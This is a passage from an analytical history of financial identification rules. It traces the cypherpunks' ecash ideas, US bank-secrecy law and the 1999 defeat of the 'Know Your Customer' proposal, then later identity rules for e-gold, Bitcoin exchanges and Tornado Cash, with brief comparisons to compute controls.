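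Bank rules could change through ordinary politics too. *US Easing Bank Rules on Big Cash Transactions* (1998), a news story that reached the cypherpunks' list, described how the Treasury would let banks stop reporting large cash transactions by certain established business customers, though banks still had to report those customers' suspicious activity. When regulators proposed a "know your customer" rule for banks that December, the list member Jim Gillogly sent what he called an "outraged letter". In *ACTION ITEM* (Gillogly, 1999), he reported that one of the agencies had received 12,198 comments, 16 of them supportive, and joked that such heavy opposition made the rule almost certain to become official policy. A month later, in *March 11 column* (Gillogly, 1999), he relayed the agency's statement that it had received over 135,000 comments and could not adopt the proposal in its current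 form. The regulators soon withdrew it.

Cypherpunks had already argued that political successes like this one would not last. In 1994 May quoted another list member, Mike Ingle, who had written that anything people gain through politics "will be lost again as soon as the society feels threatened". Congress made banks identify their customers after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which is consistent with Ingle's prediction.

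### Cryptography without permission

Hughes summed up the group's alternative as "Cypherpunks write code". Members would write privacy software and give it away. Once people around the world had copies, no government could destroy the software, and each country's laws would apply only within its borders.

Even with ecash, a customer's network connection could still identify her, so Finney wanted to combine ecash with remailers, programs based on one of Chaum's designs for untraceable messages. The customer first encrypts her message so that only the shop can read it. She then adds the shop's address and encrypts the whole package again with the remailer's public key. The remailer removes the outer layer, finds the address and forwards the inner message without her name. If she uses a chain of remailers, one honest remailer is enough to protect her. She can receive a reply by enclosing her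 own address in a form that only a remailer can decrypt. Finney thought digital cash would be pointless without such a system.

Banks were a harder problem, because few people would want ecash they couldn't exchange for ordinary money. May wrote that "know your customer" laws could shut down a digital bank "forthwith", as could tax, disclosure and money-laundering laws. A bank that failed to report certain transactions or collect its customers' Social Security numbers faced huge fines. Hughes cited an *American Banker* figure that compliance made up 14 percent of a typical US bank's operating costs. May expected established banks to insist that any newcomer bear the same burden.

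Hughes had studied these rules and thought the first digital dollars would probably come from a bank overseas, perhaps in London. He expected banks to begin with traceable digital money, which would not alarm regulators, and thought somebody could later sell anonymous transfers as an extra service. The law professor Michael Froomkin argued in *Flood Control on the Information Ocean* that people everywhere could send anonymous messages if even one country with good internet connections left anonymising services unregulated. But money is less portable than a message, and May conceded that an offshore bank would be much less useful if customers had to send it encrypted instructions and could not connect it to the normal payment system.

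Some cypherpunks tried to do without banks. A programmer using the name Pr0duct Cypher wrote Magic Money, which let anyone issue blind-signed coins by email. May recorded that the list discussed it at length but never used it for anything, since the coins were worth nothing and there was little to buy. Another member, L. Todd Masco, complained that Americans told pollsters they wanted more privacy but would not put up with any inconvenience to get it. Hughes had admitted in his manifesto that privacy extends only as far as other people's cooperation, and this was a serious weakness in the plan, because software that could hide who had paid still could not make anyone accept the coins.

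### Protecting people or weakening the state

In the *Cyphernomicon*, May listed two main concerns of the group: personal privacy and the "undermining of states and governments". He cared a great deal about the second. In *Crypto Anarchy and Virtual Communities*, he described crypto anarchy as an online form of anarcho-capitalism, the idea that markets and private contracts can replace the state. In a 1993 message republished with the manifesto, he wrote that some expected cryptography to cause the state's power to decline, and perhaps to collapse suddenly.

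May welcomed the prospect of governments losing tax revenue and having to end welfare. He asked what would happen to poor people, answered "So?" and then argued that former taxpayers would have more to give to charity. He did not try to reconcile this with democracy, which he thought had become a way for voters to take their neighbours' money. He later became more cautious about timing. In *Untraceable Digital Cash, Information Markets, and BlackNet* (May, 1997), he called it far-fetched that large numbers of people would receive untraceable salaries within the next decade or two.

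Finney was concerned about ordinary people, whose lives were increasingly recorded in databases. In *Why remailers…*, a 1992 post to the list, he praised Chaum for showing how computers could "liberate and protect people, rather than to control them". He distrusted government, but he also worried about corporations and hoped to put individuals on an equal footing with both. These aims were compatible with paying taxes. Chaum was more moderate still. He said in *E-Money (That's What I Want)* that he had never argued for total untraceability, and that his work explored the whole range between perfect anonymity and perfect identification.

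These differences affected what each man wanted from the technology. May disliked Chaum's offline coins because they identify double spenders, which requires people to prove their identity when they open an account and courts to pursue offenders. He also claimed that a payer could frame the recipient of a coin by quickly spending it again, but in Chaum's design this would expose only the payer. By 1997 May was complaining that Chaum seemed to favour a "banker-friendly" system that hid the payer but not the recipient. He preferred the work of Ian Goldberg at Berkeley, in which anyone could act as a moneychanger and hide both payer and recipient. Finney had worked on similar ideas, so on this question he was closer to May than to Chaum.

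It is unclear how many cypherpunks shared May's politics. He warned readers not to mistake his views for those of all or even most members. Libertarians were the largest group among those who spoke up, but he noted that one member, Dave Mandl, had argued for a less capitalist position, and that several others found May's own conclusions disturbing. He also called tax avoidance a motive that supporters of digital cash "don't like to talk about too loudly".

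### Kidnappers, launderers and terrorists

Bankers and government researchers worried most about ransom. Kawika Daguio of the American Bankers Association pointed out that banknotes are bulky, and that police can mark them, record their serial numbers and watch the pickup point. Ernie Brickell, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, added that if a kidnapper demanded digital cash, nobody would even know which country he was in.

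May agreed with them about the facts. Collecting the money is usually the riskiest part of extortion, and untraceable cash would remove most of that risk. A US ban would not help much, since an extortionist could order the victim to buy coins from a foreign bank. Contract killing would become easier too, because the client could avoid meeting a hired killer who might be an FBI agent. An anonymous third party could hold the fee until the victim was dead. May called such uses "terrible to consider", but in the *Cyphernomicon* he also wrote that some politicians deserved to die and that anonymous markets for assassination would have some good effects. He recalled describing these markets in 1988 to Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, who was "aghast" and told him it was immoral to keep working on the idea.

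List members used the phrase "Four Horsemen of the Infocalypse" to joke that officials named the same groups whenever they wanted to restrict privacy. The version quoted in FoAM's *The Four Horsemen* lists drug dealers, money launderers, terrorists and paedophiles. May replied more seriously that locked doors and closed curtains also hide crimes, yet free countries do not ban them or search homes at random. He added that people can buy most things with cash without showing identification, apart from a few items such as guns and explosives. He concluded that a general duty to identify payers would break with tradition.

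The comparison with locked doors has a weakness, because police with a warrant can break down a door but cannot break the blinding on a coin. Brickell's group tried to restore something like the warrant by designing coins that were normally private but that the authorities could trace if necessary. May replied that there was "no middle ground" and that digital cash was either traceable or not. Chaum's offline coins, which are traceable only after double spending, are a counterexample. But May had a practical point, because if users can swap partly traceable coins through an anonymous moneychanger, the traceable part may not stay that way for long.

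Others argued that a ban would affect the wrong people. The software engineer Mark Grant, in a 1995 article quoted by The Monetary Future (2009), accepted that digital cash had some value to the Four Horsemen but asked whether banning it would harm them more than legitimate users. May thought criminals would be the last to give it up, because they had the most to gain. He did not consider money laundering a crime, and he noted that governments disagree about who is a criminal, giving the example of a woman seeking information about birth control in a country that forbids it. That argument is strong for people living under repressive governments but weak for the family of a kidnapping victim, to whom May offered only the hope that society would find ways to limit the worst effects.

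May's final defence was that states had killed a hundred million or more people in the twentieth century, and he found it hard to imagine crypto anarchy causing anything as bad. The comparison helps his case only if untraceable money would make such states weaker or rarer, which he mostly assumed rather than argued. He also wrote that nuclear and biological weapons had once been his only clear exceptions to the view that nobody should stop a technology before people start using it. Some later supporters of identity checks on compute would put advanced AI in the same class.

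### Digital money in *Extropy*

Several of these people were also Extropians, members of a transhumanist movement that wanted to use technology to extend human life and abilities. According to *Cypherpunk Realism*, Finney came to the first cypherpunk meetings because May, a "fellow Extropian", had invited him. Finney kept his interest in life extension, and the Alcor foundation preserved his body at low temperature when he died in 2014, according to the Nakamoto Institute's *Hal Finney*. Eliezer Yudkowsky also joined the Extropians' mailing list, and later called for strict controls on AI chips.

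Finney wrote his introduction to electronic cash for the movement's magazine, *Extropy*. It appeared in a 1993 issue, according to the contents list in Neural Archive's *Extropy n.2*, alongside articles by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the magazine's editor, Max More, and a piece on computers built from molecule-sized parts. Finney adapted his argument to these readers, saying that Extropians would find legal limits on the use of information unacceptable. He also warned that banking regulations would slow down digital cash, and reported a prediction that digital cash might first succeed on a black market where "crypto-hackers" traded information. The Extropians had a small market, an exchange called HEx with a currency called the thorne. May bought some thornes with real money but found too little trading to do anything with them.

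*Extropy* returned to the subject in a 1995 issue that included Grant's article. *Digital Cash*, an online history, describes the issue's cover as a banknote for "Fifteen Hayeks" from the "Virtual Bank of Extropolis", with a portrait of the economist Friedrich Hayek. About half the articles were about electronic cash. Hayek had wanted to end the state's monopoly on issuing money, while Chaum wanted to protect payments from surveillance. Reason's *How 1990s Libertarians Laid the Groundwork for Cryptocurrency* notes that these were different goals, although More took inspiration from both. A private currency could record every payment its users made, and DigiCash's American customers spent anonymous coins denominated in ordinary US dollars.

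## How banks came to identify their customers

Customers in St. Louis first needed an ordinary account at Mark Twain Bank to use ecash. American banks had been recording who owned new accounts since 1972 under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which, despite its name, gives the government more access to bank records. Banks did not have to verify customers' names until three decades later, after regulators had proposed and abandoned a much broader rule.

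### Records and reports under the Bank Secrecy Act

In 1970, Congress was worried about Americans using secret accounts in Switzerland and elsewhere to evade tax and hide the proceeds of crime. It was also worried about some large banks that had stopped photographing the cheques their customers wrote, which left investigators without evidence. Its bill to address these problems started as a response to the foreign accounts. The bill's author, Representative Wright Patman, said the Justice Department then pointed out an urgent need for better records at home.

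In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court described the Treasury's rules under the Bank Secrecy Act. A bank had to record the identity and taxpayer number of anyone with a financial interest in an account opened after June 1972. It also had to copy cheques of more than $100 and keep most of its records for five years. The Treasury had first wanted copies of every cheque, but a task force concluded that a $100 minimum would not greatly hamper law enforcement. An official estimated that the minimum would exempt 90 percent of personal cheques.

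These records stayed at the bank until an investigator obtained them with a subpoena or other legal instrument, but reports went to the government automatically. Whenever a customer deposited or withdrew more than $10,000 in cash, the bank had to send the tax authority a form with the customer's name, address, occupation and Social Security number. The Treasury could share the form with any federal agency that gave a written reason for wanting it.

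The $10,000 threshold has not risen with inflation. If it had, it would now be roughly $80,000, so banks report much smaller transactions, in real terms, than they did in the 1970s. According to *Treasury's 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026), a summary by the law firm Debevoise, the Treasury has talked about modernising its reporting thresholds but did not list any rule to change them.

### Shultz and Miller

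Bankers, depositors and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) challenged the Act, mainly under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. They argued that a bank copying cheques on government orders acts as a government agent and in effect seizes its customers' papers. In 1974 six of the nine Supreme Court justices rejected this argument. They held that keeping a record was not a search, because the government still needed legal process to see the record. They declined to decide several of the customers' other complaints because the depositors had not said that they made cash transactions above $10,000, and nobody had yet demanded records that would expose the ACLU's members.

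Justice Lewis Powell voted with the majority but wrote that financial transactions "can reveal much about a person's activities, associations, and beliefs", and that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions. Justice William O. Douglas dissented. He thought cheques would lead investigators to a person's doctors, creditors, political allies, church and magazines. Chaum later had much the same worry about a dossier society. Douglas argued that if the government could demand records just because they were useful in criminal investigations, it could equally demand reports from every bookshop, hardware shop and pharmacy.

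In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a case in which investigators had obtained a suspect's bank records. In January 1973 firemen in Georgia put out a fire in a warehouse rented to Mitch Miller and found a 7,500-gallon distillery and 175 gallons of untaxed whiskey. Treasury agents took subpoenas to his two banks. The banks showed the agents microfilm of his accounts and gave them copies of cheques and deposit slips, without telling him. At his trial, prosecutors used the cheques to help show that he had rented a van and bought radio equipment, sheet metal and pipe.

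Miller argued that the subpoenas were defective and that the court should exclude the records. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no Fourth Amendment interest in them, because they belonged to the banks and he had voluntarily shown their contents to bank employees, taking the risk that the banks would pass them on. The ruling applied even though the Bank Secrecy Act required the banks to keep copies. Justice William Brennan dissented, relying on a California decision which reasoned that people need a bank account to take part in modern economic life, so they have little choice about disclosing their affairs to a bank.

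Together, the two decisions left customers with almost no opportunity to object. In 1974 the court ruled that it was too early to object because the government had not asked for anyone's records, and in 1976 it ruled that the records were not the customer's to protect. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented in both cases and had predicted this outcome in the first. In 2018 the court declined to apply the same reasoning to records of a mobile phone's past locations, but it left *Miller* in place for banks.

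Congress restored some protection with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978. *Banking's Proposed "Know Your Customer" Rules* (Murphy, 2001), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that the act sets procedures federal agencies must follow to get an individual's bank records, but makes an exception for anything banks must report under another federal law. A bank customer's privacy therefore depends mostly on statutes, which Congress can change, and each new reporting duty reduces that privacy.

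### The "Know Your Customer" proposal of 1998

A cash report depends only on the amount, so a bank clerk doesn't have to judge whether the customer is doing anything wrong. In April 1996 banks also became responsible for reporting suspicious transactions, including those that were unusual for the customer. To recognise these, a bank needs some idea of what the customer usually does. Many banks already had informal procedures for this, but there were embarrassing failures. Murphy mentions Citibank, whose private banking service had helped Raúl Salinas, brother of a former president of Mexico, move large sums to Switzerland.

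On 7 December 1998, the Federal Reserve and three other banking regulators proposed nearly identical rules to make "Know Your Customer" programs compulsory. Under the Federal Reserve (1998) version, every bank would need a written program by April 2000. The bank would have to establish who its new customers were, where their money came from and what transactions they were likely to make. It would then monitor their accounts for unexpected transactions and decide whether to report them.

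This would have been fairly undemanding for most people. If a customer's only income was a salary paid into the account, the bank could note that as the source of funds and expect withdrawals for ordinary living expenses. It could set limits for a class of similar accounts and review only the transactions that exceeded them. But it might have to review nearly all the transactions of rich clients with private bankers. The bank would also have to identify the people who benefited from trusts and investment companies.

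The guidance on identification was stricter. The Federal Reserve suggested that bank staff might visit a customer's address or call back to check a telephone number. It regarded a driver's licence from another state only as secondary evidence, to support stronger proof. Banks should turn away anyone who refused to answer, and would have to produce a customer's documents for inspectors within 48 hours of a request.

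The Federal Reserve acknowledged that some customers might see the questions as an unnecessary intrusion, and it asked the public whether the benefits would outweigh any "actual or perceived invasion of personal privacy". It also saw an advantage in applying the rule to every bank, because banks that already asked such questions found it hard to persuade customers to answer when competitors did not ask. Under a uniform rule, customers could not avoid the questions by switching to another bank.

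One of the main disagreements was over whether banks should compete on privacy. Gregory Nojeim of the ACLU said in American Banker's *Privacy Advocates Make Hay From Failed Laundering Rule* that they should, as they do on interest rates. James Sloan, the director of FinCEN, replied that he did not want criminals "to be able to shop around for easy targets". Both had a point, because a bank that asks few questions attracts criminals as well as customers who value their privacy.

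### A quarter of a million comments

Opposition began before the proposal was official. In November 1998 Hettinga (1998), who was active on the cypherpunks' list, forwarded an alert from campaigners against national identity cards, who said that only an uproar from ordinary Americans could stop the proposal. The cypherpunks passed on news and wrote letters, but larger organisations ran the campaign. The most effective was the Libertarian Party, which opened a website on 17 February 1999 where visitors could send comments directly to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), one of the four regulators. By the time comments closed on 8 March, the site had generated 171,268 of them, about two thirds of the FDIC's total, according to the party's *Know Your Customer Victory?* (1999).

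The ACLU worked with groups on the right as well as the left. Nojeim told Congress that the rule treated every customer as guilty until proven innocent. In an ACLU statement, he imagined a fifth grader who opens a savings account for her allowance and then has to worry that a generous gift from her grandparents "may bring federal agents to her door". The example is somewhat unfair to the proposal, which told banks to look for patterns and other signs of risk rather than report every unexpected transaction. But it did illustrate how banks would start with an idea of each customer's normal behaviour and look more closely at departures from it.

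The FDIC's *Minimum Security Devices and Procedures and Bank Secrecy Act Compliance* (1999) reported that the banks and trade groups that commented on the proposal also uniformly opposed it. They complained about the cost, particularly for small banks, and expected to lose customers to financial firms the rule would not cover. They also worried about their customers' privacy, and some did not want to divert staff from preparing their computers for the year 2000. The Federal Reserve had estimated that each institution would need only ten to thirty hours to write its program, because most already had the necessary information.

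The FDIC received 254,394 comments, of which 105 supported the rule. The comments show how strongly some people felt, but they are a poor guide to public opinion as a whole, since most came through a campaign site that made objecting almost effortless. A spokesman for the Libertarian Party, which collected them, told American Banker that the site had also produced a valuable list of 180,000 potential donors and members. Politicians still took notice of the comments, and the Senate voted 88 to 0 to express support for dropping the rule. All four regulators withdrew it in late March 1999.

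The withdrawal changed less than the campaigners had hoped. Banks still had to report suspicious transactions, and many kept their informal procedures. In April the FDIC told bank executives in a letter, *Know Your Customer* (1999), that its support for the Bank Secrecy Act had not diminished "in any manner". Murphy found that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had meanwhile investigated money laundering and then imposed requirements much like the abandoned rule on several international banks. The Libertarian Party had warned that officials could quietly bring the proposal back once the outcry subsided.

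### Section 326 and compulsory identification

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Section 326 required the Treasury to set minimum standards for identifying people who open accounts. The Treasury and the banking regulators proposed a rule in July 2002 and issued the final version, *Customer Identification Programs for Banks, Savings Associations, Credit Unions* (2003), the following April.

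This customer identification program was narrower than the 1998 proposal. It covered a customer's name and other identifying details, but not the source of the customer's money or the transactions the bank should expect. It also added a requirement, set out in eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, that the bank check whether a customer appears on any list of known or suspected terrorists that the Treasury has designated for this purpose. The bank must tell customers why it is asking for their details, and the rule includes a sample notice that mentions "the funding of terrorism and money laundering activities".

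The rule lets a bank open an account for a person who has applied for a taxpayer number but not yet received it. A bank can also rely on another financial institution's identity check if a federal regulator supervises that institution and the institution certifies every year, under a contract, that it runs its own anti-money-laundering program. Fewer firms then need to ask a customer for the same documents, but this works only when both firms are supervised, which cloud companies that sell through foreign resellers cannot count on.

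Regulators later adopted most of the rest of the 1998 proposal. A FinCEN rule that took effect in 2018 required banks to identify the beneficial owners of companies, understand the purpose of each customer relationship, and monitor accounts against a risk profile. Banks still do not have to establish where every customer's money comes from, though they must do so for some riskier clients, such as foreigners with large private banking accounts. The 2018 rule drew no public campaign comparable to the one in 1999. Regulators had secured the most visible part of the proposal, the identity check, soon after a terrorist attack, and they added the less visible parts once customers were used to showing identification.

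### Section 311 and special measures

Section 311 of the same Act, which deals with foreign banks and countries, is a version of a measure proposed in Congress before the attacks. In a briefing updated on 31 August 2001, Murphy described bills by Representative John LaFalce and Senator John Kerry that would have let the Treasury impose extra requirements on American banks when they dealt with countries of "primary money laundering concern". The attacks gave Congress a reason to pass a version of the measure quickly.

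The Treasury can apply the label to a foreign country, a foreign financial institution, a type of account, or a class of transactions involving a foreign country. It must first consult other agencies and weigh factors set out in the law. It can then choose among five special measures, which FFIEC describes in its manual for bank inspectors:

1. Banks keep records of certain transactions, or report them, including the names and addresses of the people involved.
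2. Banks take reasonable steps to find out who really owns accounts that foreigners hold in the United States.
3. If a foreign bank lets its own customers use its American account directly, the American bank identifies those customers.
4. The American bank does the same for customers whose payments pass through a correspondent account, which is an account that one bank holds at another to move money on its customers' behalf.
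5. Banks refuse to open or keep such accounts for the foreign bank, or do so only under conditions.

The fifth measure is the most severe, because a foreign bank without a correspondent account in the United States has great difficulty making payments in dollars. For that reason, the Treasury can impose it only by regulation, normally after the public has had a chance to comment. It can impose the other four immediately by order, but only for a limited time, and it must propose a permanent rule alongside the order.

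FinCEN used the fifth measure against Iran's banks in 2019. Debevoise's list of pending rules for 2026 includes one against MBaer Merchant Bank in Switzerland and another against transactions involving ten Mexican gambling establishments. The 2024 cloud proposal would let BIS take its own special measures against foreign customers or whole countries.

Under section 311, an American bank screens people who are not its customers and may never have visited the United States. The Treasury has little direct power over a bank in Zurich, but it can set conditions on that bank's access to dollars. The government could similarly set conditions on access to computing power when American companies own most of the advanced chips.

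### What the rules achieve and cost

Nobody has a good measure of how well these rules work. In 2011 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities worldwide seize or freeze much less than 1 percent, and probably about 0.2 percent, of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. This share is the money seized divided by the money laundered, and both amounts are uncertain. Official records of seizures are incomplete. The UN office combined earlier studies to estimate that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, with a range of 2.1 to 4 percent of the world economy. If they laundered only half as much, the share seized would still be around 0.4 percent. The exact percentage is little better than a guess, but it is safe to conclude that seizures are small.

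FinCEN counted about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports and 20.8 million reports on large cash transactions in the 2023 fiscal year. Banks have good reason to report when in doubt, because they can get into serious trouble for missing a suspicious transaction but rarely for reporting an innocent one. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 of them in 2018 and found that law enforcement followed up on a median of 4 percent of their suspicious activity reports. The institute was arguing for lighter rules, and its figure leaves out some uses of the reports, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank.

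A survey of investigators gives a more favourable picture. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2020 that more than 72 percent of the staff it surveyed at six federal law enforcement agencies had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in their work between 2015 and 2018. This is the best evidence that seizure rates leave out much of the reports' benefit, because a report may help identify an accomplice or find a witness without leading to a seizure. But the survey doesn't show how many cases would have failed without the reports. In Miller's case, investigators had already found his distillery because of a fire by the time his bank records gave them "one or two" leads.

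Defenders also argue that the rules deter crime. Patman admitted in 1970 that his bill would not provide "perfect crime prevention", but thought it would greatly increase the risk of discovery for anyone hiding money abroad. Seizure statistics omit fraudsters who give up because no bank will open an account under a false name. They also omit those who switch to cash or a less careful bank in another country, in which case the rules have only moved the crime. The low seizure rate therefore does not prove that the rules fail, but after more than fifty years the defenders have no comparable figure for deterrence, and it is reasonable to count that against their argument.

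The direct costs are moderate. In 1971 Bank of America spent $392,000 complying with the microfilming rules, about 0.2 percent of its net income. Later duties were more expensive. GAO found in 2020 that compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act cost about 2 percent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks in its sample of eleven, and less than 1 percent at each of the three largest. These shares are well below the 14 percent that Hughes quoted to the cypherpunks, although his figure covered all kinds of regulation. Small banks spend a larger share because some of the work is the same whatever a bank's size.

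In a 2018 survey of banks near the Mexican border, GAO estimated that 80 percent limited or refused accounts for customers they considered at high risk of money laundering, because such customers attracted closer attention from regulators. Many of these customers were small businesses that handled a lot of cash. The survey could not show how many had done anything wrong, and some banks said they had closed accounts after seeing suspicious activity. Still, some honest businesses probably lost their accounts because of the kind of work they did.

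If cloud companies faced the same incentives as banks, they too might refuse customers from certain countries to avoid the work of checking them. A high compute threshold would mean fewer customers to check, but each refusal could matter more because few companies can supply tens of thousands of AI chips.

### Customer checks and immigration status in 2026

A few months after the 1998 proposal failed, the ACLU warned that organisations would increasingly collect sensitive information for one purpose and use it for another. May and Finney had predicted the same of databases in general. Executive Order 14406, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2026, is a fairly direct test of that prediction. It directs the Treasury and banking regulators to strengthen customer checks, partly because of the risks he believes immigrants without legal status pose to lenders. Debevoise's *Executive Order Targets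 Potential Risks of “Non-Work-Authorized Populations”* (2026) notes that the order left many important questions to later rules.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used the language of the banking rules to justify the change. In remarks quoted by Boston 25 News, he asked, "So how do you know your customer" if you don't know whether they are in the country legally? Under the narrower test in the 2003 rule, a bank knows its customers if it can reasonably believe they are who they claim to be. A foreign passport is enough for that, whatever the holder's immigration status.

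The administration has two arguments for going further. It says that employers who hire people illegally may hide wages and evade payroll taxes, a traditional concern of anti-money-laundering rules, and that borrowers who face deportation may be unable to repay their loans. The second argument concerns credit risk, which a lender might well consider without any customer identification program. There is little evidence on the size of either problem. Banker & Tradesman pointed out that banks had never collected information on citizenship or immigration status, so there were no reliable public figures on how much risk these customers posed.

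The final order does not require banks to ask every customer about citizenship. Banks had lobbied against such a requirement for months, arguing that it would be expensive and require vast amounts of paperwork. According to the accounting firm KPMG, the order is meant to ensure that banks can ask about legal status and work authorisation when other risk factors justify it. The order also directs regulators to consider the risks of consular identification cards, which foreign governments issue to their citizens abroad and which some immigrants use to open accounts (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

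An advisory followed on 5 June, with warning signs to help banks decide which transactions to report as suspicious. According to the consumer law organisation NCLC, these include payments through labour brokers and account applications made with an individual taxpayer identification number (ITIN) by people whose legal status the bank has not verified. In July, Debevoise found no plan for formal rules on the Treasury's agenda, but in November FinCEN proposed a revised due diligence rule that would stop banks from relying on ITINs, according to ABA Banking Journal.

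These events bear out much of the fear about new uses. Officials could not search old bank files for citizenship because banks had never asked about it, so they took a procedure that Congress had created after a terrorist attack and began to adapt it to immigration policy. But banks must keep each customer's identification number and, where they relied on a document, record its type and where it was issued. A bank could therefore use its old files to pick out many of the accounts that customers opened with ITINs or consular cards, without asking for more information.

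## Identity rules reach digital money, from e-gold to stablecoins

The customer identification rule of 2003 applied to banks, but by then people could also send each other money through online systems that no bank ran. To learn who was using these systems, the government had to find someone who could ask users for identification, which was easy when one company ran the system but much harder when nobody did.

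### E-gold and its operator

E-gold opened in 1996 and let people pay online in private currencies backed by precious metals, according to Reason's *Testing Medal* (2007). Customers bought e-gold with dollars from an exchanger, a business that converted between the two. Prosecutors alleged that customers needed only a working email address to open an account, according to the Department of Justice's *Digital Currency Business E-Gold Indicted for Money Laundering and Illegal Money Transmitting* (2007).

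The company ran all the accounts and could see payments between them, but it did not reliably know who owned them. With ecash, by contrast, Chaum's bank knew its customers' names but could not see whom they paid.

The US Secret Service raided e-gold in 2005, and in April 2007 a federal grand jury indicted the company, its affiliate Gold & Silver Reserve and their three owners. The charges included conspiracy to launder money and operating an unlicensed money transmitting business. A money transmitter is a business, not necessarily a bank, that accepts money or a substitute for it from one person and passes it on to another person or place. It must register with the Treasury and follow anti-money-laundering rules.

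The defendants pleaded guilty in July 2008. The two companies agreed to forfeit $1.75 million, verify their customers' identities, report suspicious activity and accept regular supervision by the tax authority, according to the Department of Justice's *Digital Currency Business E-Gold Pleads Guilty to Money Laundering* (2008). According to the plea documents, E-gold kept opening accounts without checks although it knew that criminals were using them. It also helped design a system that encouraged users it had caught in criminal activity to move the proceeds to other e-gold accounts. Prosecutors might have charged a company for this conduct even if it had known every customer's name.

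Still, Jeffrey Taylor, the US attorney in Washington, said the case meant that digital currency providers everywhere were "now on notice" to comply with federal banking laws. The government could enforce those laws against e-gold because its founder, Douglas Jackson, lived in Florida and the company could close any account it chose.

### Bitcoin and the exchanges

Later in 2008, someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto published the design for Bitcoin, a currency with no company behind it. The system started running in January 2009, and Hal Finney, who had explained ecash to the cypherpunks, received the first payment from Nakamoto.

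Bitcoin replaces the bank's records with a public ledger called a blockchain. Thousands of computers hold copies of it. Some of them, called miners, compete to add the next batch of payments and earn new coins for doing so. A user receives money at an address, a short code derived from a public key, and spends the money by signing a message with the matching private key. Anyone can check the ledger to see whether the sender has already spent the coins, so catching double spending doesn't require a bank. Users don't have to give their names to the system, and no company has the power to add that requirement.

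FinCEN (2013) responded by dividing the people involved into three groups. A user obtains virtual currency to buy goods or services. An exchanger trades it, as a business, for ordinary money or another virtual currency. An administrator issues a currency as a business and has the authority to redeem it, as e-gold did. Exchangers and administrators are generally money transmitters, but users are not.

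Bitcoin has no administrator, so the rules applied mainly to exchangers. The guidance also treated miners as money transmitters if they sold their new coins for dollars, but not if they spent them on goods. FinCEN relaxed this rule in 2014 for miners acting only for themselves.

Money transmitters have lighter identification duties than banks. They do not need a full customer identification program, but they must have procedures for verifying customers and must collect identifying information for transfers above $3,000. In practice, large exchanges ask for a passport or driver's licence when a customer signs up, much as a bank does.

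Finney had pointed out in 1995 that the authorities could trace the recipient of ecash only if people had to identify themselves when they deposited it. Exchanges came to be a similar point for checking identity in Bitcoin. Someone who earns and spends only bitcoin may never need an exchange, but most people eventually want dollars.

### The travel rule

An exchange knows its own customers but not the people they pay. The "travel rule", which US regulators wrote for wire transfers in the 1990s, partly fills this gap. When a customer sends more than $3,000, the sending firm must pass the customer's name, address and account number to the next firm, along with any details it has about the recipient. FinCEN confirmed in 2019 that the rule covers virtual currency. That year the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, called on its members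 to apply a similar rule.

Suppose Alice has an account at one exchange and sends $4,000 worth of bitcoin to Bob, who has an account at another. The blockchain records the amount and the bitcoin addresses but not names, so Alice's exchange has to send her details to Bob's exchange separately. Bob's exchange then holds Alice's name and physical address, even though she has never been its customer. A thief who breaks into either exchange can learn about both Alice and Bob.

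The rule doesn't work if Bob keeps his private key on his own computer, which is usually called using a self-hosted wallet, because no firm on his side can receive Alice's details or confirm who he is.

### Why Bitcoin is easier to trace than ecash

Bitcoin is pseudonymous, though people often describe it as anonymous, and its pseudonyms are not very strong. Suppose Alice buys half a bitcoin from an exchange that has a copy of her passport, moves it to her own address, and spends 0.1 of it at a bookshop. Bitcoin software normally spends an entire earlier payment and returns the change, so, leaving aside fees, the ledger shows 0.1 going to the bookshop and 0.4 to a second address that also belongs to Alice. If she later sends the 0.4 to a political campaign that has published its address, the exchange can follow the money from her to the campaign. The bookshop can also follow it and see how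 much change she had left.

An observer has to guess that the second address is Alice's, but the ledger contains clues. For example, if one payment draws on several addresses, the same person probably controls all of them, because the payment needs a signature for each. Using a new address every time makes tracing harder but doesn't prevent it.

Chaum's bank could not do any of this, because it could not match withdrawals with deposits, and shops and strangers saw even less than the bank. Anyone can see Bitcoin's whole payment history except the names, which exchanges can supply. The ledger is also permanent, so a mistake that reveals Alice's identity today can expose payments she made ten years ago. Removing the bank therefore made Bitcoin harder to regulate than ecash but gave its users less privacy from investigators.

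Courts now accept this kind of tracing as evidence. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov for operating Bitcoin Fog, a service that tried to hide where its customers' bitcoin came from. The court found the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

### Tornado Cash, a mixer made of software

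Bitcoin Fog was a mixer, a service that combines many people's payments so that someone reading the ledger cannot easily match the money going in with the money coming out. Each user hides among the others, who form the anonymity set. Honest people may want this because anyone they pay in the ordinary way can look through their other payments, but mixing is also useful to thieves.

Tornado Cash, which appeared in 2019, consisted mainly of smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain (in this case Ethereum) that run when someone sends them a transaction. It did not need an operator to hold its users' money. In 2020 its developers gave up the ability to change the central programs, so nobody could switch them off or add an identity check after that.

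In August 2022 the Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, partly because North Korean hackers had used it to launder hundreds of millions of dollars. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use the software. The Treasury normally sanctions people, companies and governments, and six users sued, arguing that a program was none of these. One said he had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine anonymously.

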